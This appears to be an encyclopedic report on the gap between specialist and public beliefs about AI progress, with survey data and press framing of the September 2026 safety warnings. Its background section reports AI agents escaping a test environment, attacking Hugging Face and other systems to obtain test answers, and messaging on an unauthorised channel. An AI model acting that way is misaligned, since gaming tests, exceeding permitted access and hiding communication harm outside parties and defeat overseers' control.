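# The public awareness gap about AI progress and news framing of AI safety warnings

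## Background: the awareness gap, news framing and the warnings of September 2026

The awareness gap is the difference between what specialists and the general public believe about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how fast it is improving. Specialists here are people who build or study AI systems for a living. Most other people know AI from chatbots and the news, which show them little of the most capable systems. Companies often run those systems internally before selling them, or without ever selling them. The gap drew unusual attention in September 2026, when researchers and then chief executives at the leading AI companies publicly warned that the technology was advancing faster than their ability to keep it safe.

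### Four questions that people run together

That month the news site Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), described two realities that seem to contradict each other. Most people find AI only modestly useful, a cleverer Google search, while many of the people building it worry that it could destroy humanity. But an opinion about today's chatbot and a fear about later systems can both be correct. Confusion starts when a writer treats them as answers to one question, and the debate about AI contains at least four:

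- What can AI do now?
- How fast is it improving?
- Will it do more good than harm?
- How likely is it to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction?

The awareness gap is about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Evidence can settle much of both, because researchers can test whether a system completes a given programming task and compare the result with last year's. Evidence can settle less about whether AI will do good, which depends partly on what a person values, or about the chance of a catastrophe, which is a forecast about something that has never happened.

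People who understand AI's abilities may still dislike it. *The three realities of AI* (Axios, April 2026) sorts people into doubters, who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots; power users, who run it around the clock; and resisters, who understand it and want no part of it. Resisters and power users may agree entirely about what AI can do, so the awareness gap is between them and the doubters. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla, was referring to people like the doubters when he wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He added that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

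The gap between specialists and the public also changes direction from one question to another. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed more than 5,000 members of the public from its panel and more than 1,000 US residents who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a paper comparing public and practitioner views, summarises the survey as finding that the AI authors were significantly more optimistic than the public about medical care, the economy and education. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, called the difference between the two groups "night and day".

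Many specialists sound worried about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, described a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on advances in AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that humans lose control of advanced systems. Journalists can therefore cite data whether they describe experts as optimistic or frightened.

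They may also have different experts in mind. Pew surveyed authors of AI papers, whereas most of the warnings of September 2026 came from employees of AI companies. Researchers who study public attitudes use the term even more loosely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a literature review, found that the "experts" in these studies are often teachers or medical practitioners, and that only a few studies compare expert and public views within one design.

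People who work on AI risk have long divided the subject into parts. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls the hypotheses his team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set out to investigate as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". "Soon" referred to timelines, or how long powerful AI will take to arrive. The slogan leaves out what AI can do today, the subject on which newspaper readers are most likely to be out of date.

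### Framing, leads and syndication

News framing is the choice of which parts of an event to stress and which to leave out. This choice can affect how readers understand the event. Suppose a town closes its main street to cars for the summer. One local paper runs the headline "Families get the high street back", and another runs "Shopkeepers fear for trade as council shuts high street". Both headlines are accurate, but someone who sees only the first will probably think better of the council than someone who sees only the second.

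A wire service is an agency such as the Associated Press (AP), Reuters or AFP whose stories other outlets buy and reprint. The lead is the opening sentence or two of a news story, where the writer states what they judge most important. Syndication is the reprinting of one outlet's story by others, often under a new headline and sometimes with cuts.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an AP report, opened with a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic and the reason for it, which was that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. The researcher's warning that AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade came several paragraphs later. The American broadcaster PBS ran the report on the afternoon of 9 September 2026, and the business magazine Fortune published it the next morning with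 the same opening sentence. A reader who saw both might have counted two sources, but the same reporter had chosen what to put first in both versions.

### Agents, misalignment and recursive self-improvement

People who have only used a chatbot know AI as a program that answers questions. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It runs a program, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each move. Agents can also work in groups, often sharing information, delegating tasks and reporting back when their part is complete (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's example, from Amazon, is a hospital system in which separate agents handle diagnosis, preventive care and medicine schedules. When an agent gets something wrong, it has already acted, whereas a chatbot has only produced bad text.

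Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor a malfunction. In an old and harmless case, developers rewarded a program for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. When agents are misaligned, the consequences can affect people other than their developers and users. By the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, agents from several companies had clearly acted against the intentions of the people who built and used them.

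Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build their more capable successors. If each generation shortens the work on the next, progress speeds up, and people have less time to understand one system before a stronger one replaces it. The term ranges from engineers using AI to write code to a system designing its own successor with no meaningful human involvement. On 9 September, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) defined it as a "hypothetical future AI" that can automatically improve its own capabilities. Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting to happen across the industry.

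That disagreement is partly about the word, but it is also about the facts, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, claimed that his engineers use AI and also thought this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

### From the 2023 letters to the summer of 2026

People in the field had issued public warnings well before September 2026. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. No general pause followed.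 Amodei now argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

The warnings of 2026 came with more specific disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, and disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) to make that call explicitly, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American watchdog that would screen the most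 advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, as he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Much of the subsequent argument depends on what happened a week later. During an internal test of hacking ability in July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their closed test environment and attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which reported the findings of an outside investigation.

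Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, in a statement headed with the words "security incident during model evaluation". The next day the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), which credited the AP, AFP and Reuters. Neither headline is false, but OpenAI's could describe a leaked password, and "went rogue" suggests a rebellion, which poorly describes agents trying to cheat on an evaluation.

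OpenAI's language hardened once it had investigated. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dated 26 August, described the agents' actions as misaligned and the episode as a "warning shot". On the same day METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, published the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), notes in the report that the review covered 7 to 13 July because OpenAI defined the incident that way. That limits what the investigators could establish about the weeks on either side, but the report still gives outsiders far more than they usually learn about an AI company's internal tests.

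About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) made clear. Axios ran a story under a headline about momentum for a "safety slowdown", which reflected the mood more accurately than the letter's request.

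According to one tally that thezvi quotes, nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and about 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### September 2026

On 6 September Pachocki published an essay favouring voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for all companies. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. The AP reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

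Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure of the race would do later.

Coxon was harder to dismiss because former colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. These statements are about the likelihood of catastrophe, so a reader could accept them all and still not know what an AI agent can do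 in an afternoon.

On 11 September Joe Benton published his own statement, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He had left two weeks earlier, before Coxon did, but explained why only after Coxon's departure. He would soon join METR. He wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". More unusually, he treated the public's ignorance as part of the danger. He argued that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he doubted that governments would find the will to restrain the companies while outsiders could not see the most advanced work.

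Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the next day, Saturday 12 September. The essay called on the industry to slow the growth in its models' abilities, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. Singh (2026) reported that day, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed within hours and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, posted "Dario is right".

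Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, had joined Musk and Altman in backing Dario Amodei by the morning of 13 September, when the Romanian site HotNews covered his post in *După Musk și Altman, fondatorul Google DeepMind îl susține pe Dario Amodei* (Ciobanu, 2026). According to the Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

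The AP soon described all this as a consensus that AI development needs to slow down, in a story that ABC News ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The four men had agreed on less than that. *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, compared their positions and found four different ones. Amodei wanted evaluators working inside the companies. Hassabis wanted an outside standards body, under federal supervision, to examine models for up to 30 days before release, and he had not offered to let evaluators into DeepMind. Altman had promised evaluators but had not yet given details. Infobae pointed out that Musk had said Amodei was right without saying what he was right about.

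## What specialists and the public believe about AI progress

In a 2024 Pew survey, 73 per cent of AI experts but only 23 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. This 50-point gap is the best-known measure of the distance between specialists and the public. The figure is sound, but it measures optimism rather than knowledge, so Axios's resisters, who understand AI but reject it, would count among the pessimists.

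Other researchers have asked for predictions that can later be checked, such as how many working hours AI will assist by 2030. On these questions the public mostly expects less than experts do, but the difference is smaller, and on a few questions the public expects more.

### Pew's two samples

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, April 2025) compared the views of 5,410 US adults, surveyed in one week of August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between mid-August and the end of October. The answers are more than two years old, which is a long time in AI.

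The survey's public sample is strong because Pew recruits its standing panel from randomly drawn home addresses, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection, and weights the answers to match the population. No register of AI experts exists, so Pew built a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024. It looked up their email addresses and asked each person to confirm that they lived in the United States and worked on AI or in a related field. The conferences covered technical research, business, policy and ethics, so an expert in the survey may train models or study their effect on hiring. Pew did not weight the experts' answers and warns that they represent only the experts who replied.

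The experts were more hopeful than the public on most topics. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to be good for the country over 20 years, against 17 per cent of the public, and 76 per cent expected to benefit personally, against 24 per cent. But about two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 per cent of each about biased decisions. Only about one in ten in either group thought AI would be good for elections.

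The experts' overall figure of 56 per cent also depended on who replied. Among the men, 63 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Together, these figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent.

One Pew question comes close to measuring beliefs about what AI can do. It found that 62 per cent of experts but only 33 per cent of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, although the two groups agreed about cashiers. The most likely explanation is that experts had followed the progress of self-driving vehicles and most other people had not.

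### How others presented the 50 points

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also cited the Pew figures. It said that experts and the US public "disagree on nearly everything about AI’s future", except elections and personal relationships, and that "on jobs alone" the gap was 50 points. The phrase "on jobs alone" is easy to misread, because Pew's 73 per cent for experts is about how people do their work, not how many jobs there will be. Only 19 per cent of experts expected AI to create jobs, and 39 per cent expected fewer.

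The next item on the same page of highlights misstates the experts' forecast for 2030. It gives the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI as 80 per cent, compared with the public's forecast of 10 per cent. The body of the chapter gives the experts' figure as 18 per cent, which matches the original survey. The error widens the gap from 8 points to 70, in the part of a long report that a hurried journalist is most likely to read.

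Some coverage was more careful. When the Pew study came out, the trade site eWeek said in the first sentence of its report that experts were more likely than the general public to be optimistic, which is what Pew had measured.

A newer comparison found specialists who were more pessimistic than Pew's. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, which the computer scientists Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin published in November 2026, covers responses they gathered in 2025 from 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Eighty-three per cent of the public group and 46 per cent of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. For its future effect the figures were 77 and 51 per cent, whereas a majority of Pew's experts expected AI to do good.

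That contrast does not show that specialists changed their minds between the surveys. Loakman and Lin recruited their respondents, most of whom live in Europe, through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. A random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which could not produce a gap of 37 points. But this sample was not random. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and 30 per cent of the respondents classed as the public worked in technology outside AI.

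### Forecasts that time can check

The best evidence of how fast people expect AI to progress comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The organisers ask the same people for numerical forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three rounds.

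The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers each time, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, most of the public group are especially engaged volunteers from earlier research, whom the organisers reweighted to resemble the US population. The public group is probably more attentive than the average person in Pew's sample.

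For most questions, each respondent gave an estimate they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. The table shows each group's median estimate, except in the last row, which shows the average probability. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
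| US work hours with help from generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| US adults using an AI companion daily, 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped discover, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity or the car, 2040 | 63% | 43% |

The public's median was lower than the experts' in 71 per cent of the forecasts, higher in 21 per cent and statistically indistinguishable in 9 per cent. Individual views overlap far more than these medians suggest. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16 per cent more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50 per cent, the expert expects faster progress in 58 per cent of pairs, and the member of the public expects at least as much progress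 in the other 42 per cent.

Careless answers do not seem to explain the difference. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

In a few cases the public expected more change than experts did. Stanford HAI notes that the public gave higher forecasts for AI's electricity use and for the chance that AI solves a major mathematical problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the public expected three companies with five or fewer employees to each be worth $10 billion by 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

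AI has advanced in mathematics years faster than either the experts or the public forecast, though the experts came closer. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The panel had forecast how AI would do on the easier tiers by 2030. The median expert also gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous questions in mathematics. The public gave higher odds. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, in November 2026.

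Specialists and the public differ moderately in their beliefs about how fast AI is improving. Both groups are guessing, and the specialists' guesses are not necessarily correct.

### The scenario question

One LEAP result is especially likely to be quoted, but it was reported incorrectly at first. Murphy and colleagues described three versions of 2030, including a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Their paper reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid version, and a 28 per cent chance for the slow one.

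The form asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, which is a different question from how likely each scenario is. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote, for example, can be almost certain that she will win.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained it in a forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Even if the organisers had asked for the probability that the panel would pick "rapid", the answers would not have measured respondents' own beliefs about AI. For example, a respondent might put the chance of rapid progress at 23 per cent, and expect the panel to recognise it 90 per cent of the time if it happens and wrongly announce it 20 per cent of the time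 if it does not. That respondent would put the chance of the panel picking "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent, rather than 23 per cent.

Respondents may not have noticed any of this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Since nobody knows which question each person thought they were answering, titotal concluded that the result will always need a caveat.

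The institute corrected the paper's wording, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, defended the design, saying that researchers can score a forecast about the panel in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He also pointed out that each of the paper's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error does not undermine the rest of the paper. That seems right, because the figures in the table above come from questions about things that researchers can count, or from a direct question about AI's importance.

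In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later asked for probabilities, though still with an imagined panel of experts as the judge. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the public gave the rapid scenario a probability of 18.1 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for the economists and 12.6 per cent for the superforecasters. These members of the public were hardly typical, since the survey took eight hours on average. Still, the result is a reason not to say flatly that the public expects slow progress. The public expects lower numbers on most specific measures, but does not clearly expect a less dramatic future overall.

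### What changed in 2026

In April and May 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the first round about how important AI will be by 2040. It uses a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 points, during a period of heavy news coverage of AI.

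The same round included a question about METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle. METR gives AI systems software tasks, records how long each takes a human expert, and works out the task length at which a system succeeds a given share of the time. Asked when a system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

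Yet the groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts for December were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. So the public expected the figure to double in eight months and then take more than ten years to rise from three hours to eight. That would be a strange slowdown for something that doubles so quickly, and it suggests that people accept the next step in a trend more easily than they project the trend forward. The figure passed the public's December forecast on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

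The institute also asked a version of Pew's question about the next 20 years. It found that 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, close to Pew's 56 per cent. Among the public, 42 per cent expected this, compared with 17 per cent in Pew's survey. The higher figure is not good evidence that Americans warmed to AI, because the LEAP public consists largely of people who like taking part in research. The size of the gap in optimism between experts and the public evidently depends a great deal on who is counted as the public.

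### What people know about AI today

None of these studies properly tested what people think AI can already do, which is also part of the awareness gap. LEAP's organisers told respondents the current level before asking them to forecast work hours. That makes sense for forecasting, but it hides any difference in what respondents already knew.

Other figures measure how informed people feel. Stanford HAI reports that 47 per cent of US adults said in 2025 that they had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022, and that more than half of respondents in a 30-country Ipsos poll said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Both results are self-reports that cannot be checked against a correct answer.

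In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked US adults what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Nearly half thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it follows a script of prewritten replies. The underlying model composes each reply piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training. ChatGPT can also search the web, so the database answer is not absurd. But a database can return only what somebody has put into it, so people who think ChatGPT works that way have little reason to expect an AI program to find an unknown security flaw or prove a new theorem.

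However, people can know what a system can do without knowing how it works. Searchlight also did not put the question to specialists. Loakman and Lin cite some contrary evidence, an Australian study from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, in which most people had an adequate working understanding of AI even when they thought they did not. In the one item of their own survey that touches on ability, 74 per cent of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, against 32 per cent of practitioners, but the two groups may simply disagree about what "creative" means.

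The evidence for a gap between what specialists and the public believe AI can do now is mostly indirect, although this should be the easiest question to settle. A good test would be to show both groups the same list of tasks and ask which ones current systems can complete.

### Slower progress and more worry

The public expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do on most measures, but is also more worried about it. In Pew's survey, 51 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of experts. These findings are compatible if worry depends on more than the speed of progress.

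People who expect less AI progress than experts do can still have more to fear from it. A cashier might expect AI to assist one working hour in ten by 2030, while an economist expects nearly two in ten. If the cashier thinks the affected hours will be hers, she has more to fear from her forecast than the economist has from his. Pew's findings are consistent with this: 43 per cent of the public expected AI to harm them personally, against 15 per cent of experts, and 56 per cent of the public were highly concerned about job losses, against 25 per cent of experts. The next section discusses the reasons for these differences, such as money, trust and experience of the tools.

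Specialists are more worried than the public about large-scale disasters caused by AI, the reverse of the gap in Pew's survey. In the spring of 2026, before the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, LEAP asked about the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median answers of 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

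### Disagreement among the experts

Experts are divided about the worst outcomes. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Respondents disagreed in their written explanations about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

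The experts are just as divided on more ordinary matters. In the first rounds, a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10 per cent. Occupation explains little of this disagreement. Only 32 of the organisers' 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference, not far from what chance would produce. Murphy and colleagues therefore found no support for the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and AI company employees are enthusiastic.

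Leaders of AI companies expect faster progress than other experts do. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. LEAP's experts forecast when most of their panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The term roughly meant a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

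The company leaders who issued warnings in September 2026 therefore expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert, but that is no reason to dismiss them. Progress in mathematics outpaced the panel's forecasts within about a year, and its date of 2050 may also be too late.

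## Why the two groups see AI progress differently

AI company leaders may expect faster progress than LEAP's experts partly because they have already seen some of it. In its September 2026 column on the "AI twilight zone", Axios compared a typical mid-career manager with a typical data scientist at Anthropic. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations, and does not understand the hype. The data scientist watches rapidly improving systems all day, then spends nights and weekends with other enthusiasts discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity.

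The comparison mixes several possible causes of the awareness gap. The data scientist has newer models than the manager, uses them for longer and on harder problems, and can judge the results. She also chose to work in the industry and is paid by it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

### Models the public has not seen

The big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead, according to Axios. Their staff therefore often warn about progress that outsiders cannot see. Companies restrict access to some models for longer. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI first offered its model Sol only to trusted partners and selected organisations. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to a small number of organisations three months after revealing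 it.

Early access to new models probably helps explain why company leaders and outside experts see AI progress differently, but it explains much less of the gap between outside experts and the public. Most of LEAP's experts came from outside the industry and presumably can use only released products, yet the panel still expected more progress than the public did on most questions. A head start of a few months also can't explain much of the difference between company leaders and someone who last tried a chatbot in 2024.

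### Free versions and simple tasks

Karpathy thinks the gap starts with which version of AI people have tried. In a thread on 9 April, he contrasted people who had tried only free ChatGPT or its voice mode with people who pay for the newest agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics and research. Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The AI Capability Gap* that the thread put into words something that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had felt for months.

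The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the voice mode, for example, ran on a much older and weaker model, although people might expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest. When Willison asked it for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024.

Surveys show that most people use AI lightly. In March 2026 Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 US adults for the research group Epoch AI. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 62 per cent of those users did only one or two quick tasks on the day they used it most. The table shows what they had ever done with AI.

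| Use | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Looking up information or getting recommendations | 80% |
| Writing or editing text | 59% |
| Getting advice or learning | 55% |
| Technical work, such as mathematics or programming | 37% |
| Using a system that completed tasks autonomously | 9% |

The last figure is about one US adult in twenty. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern from February, when 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, most often to search for information. ChatGPT's usage records are consistent with the surveys. In 2025 OpenAI found that three-quarters of consumer conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and that coding was a niche use. Those three uses still led in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

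Few people pay for the better versions. WKNO's *A handful of American households pay for AI* (2026) cites Bank of America customer transactions suggesting that about 3 per cent of households were paying in February. OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly 6 per cent. These figures leave out many people with paid access through work. In the Ipsos poll, 10 per cent of adults had Microsoft Copilot through an employer or school.

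Free users of ChatGPT could send its default model ten messages every five hours before the service moved them to a weaker one. In an Ipsos survey, a quarter of AI users were unsure whether a service had ever moved them to a less capable version, so they may not know which model they are judging.

The best evidence that people were judging AI by its weaker versions comes from August 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were then far better at difficult questions than ordinary chat models, but users had to pick them from a confusing menu. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reported in *Mass Intelligence* (One Useful Thing) that fewer than 7 per cent of paying ChatGPT customers regularly chose the reasoning model o3, and that almost no free users had regular access to such models. OpenAI then launched GPT-5, which chose a model automatically. Within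 days, 24 per cent of paying customers and 7 per cent of free users were using reasoning models on a given day, according to a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman quoted in Willison (2025).

Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) cited the low use of reasoning models to explain why only a third of Americans who had tried a chatbot found it extremely or very useful, half the rate among AI experts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had compared the opinions of people who used reasoning models with those of similar people who did not.

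Price cannot be the whole explanation, because people on the same plan use it very differently. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measured how much text the model generated while reasoning about requests from subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan. It generated seven times as much for a user at the 95th percentile as for the median user, and 15 times as much for the average OpenAI employee. Companies show a similar gap, which is growing. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* found that the top tenth of firms by AI usage generated 8.3 times as much output per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026.

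heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that the company treats heavier use as proof of productivity and would itself profit from more of it. The objection is fair, but it applies to the claim about productivity. The figures are still good evidence that OpenAI's staff and its ordinary customers have very different experiences of the same product.

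Practice may also affect how people see AI progress. In a March 2024 passage quoted in Carrigan's *The GAI literacy divide increasingly opening up* (2024), Mollick described people who give a model poor instructions, get poor results, conclude that it does not work and never learn to use it well. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found some support for this. More active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot completed more tasks, and the difference was often largest on complex ones. But the pattern did not appear in a second set of conversations, and the AI used to label the data often wrongly marked concrete requests as completed tasks. Mollick had changed his mind by August 2025, when he wrote that special prompting techniques no longer helped much.

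Inexperience with AI may also be declining quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August.

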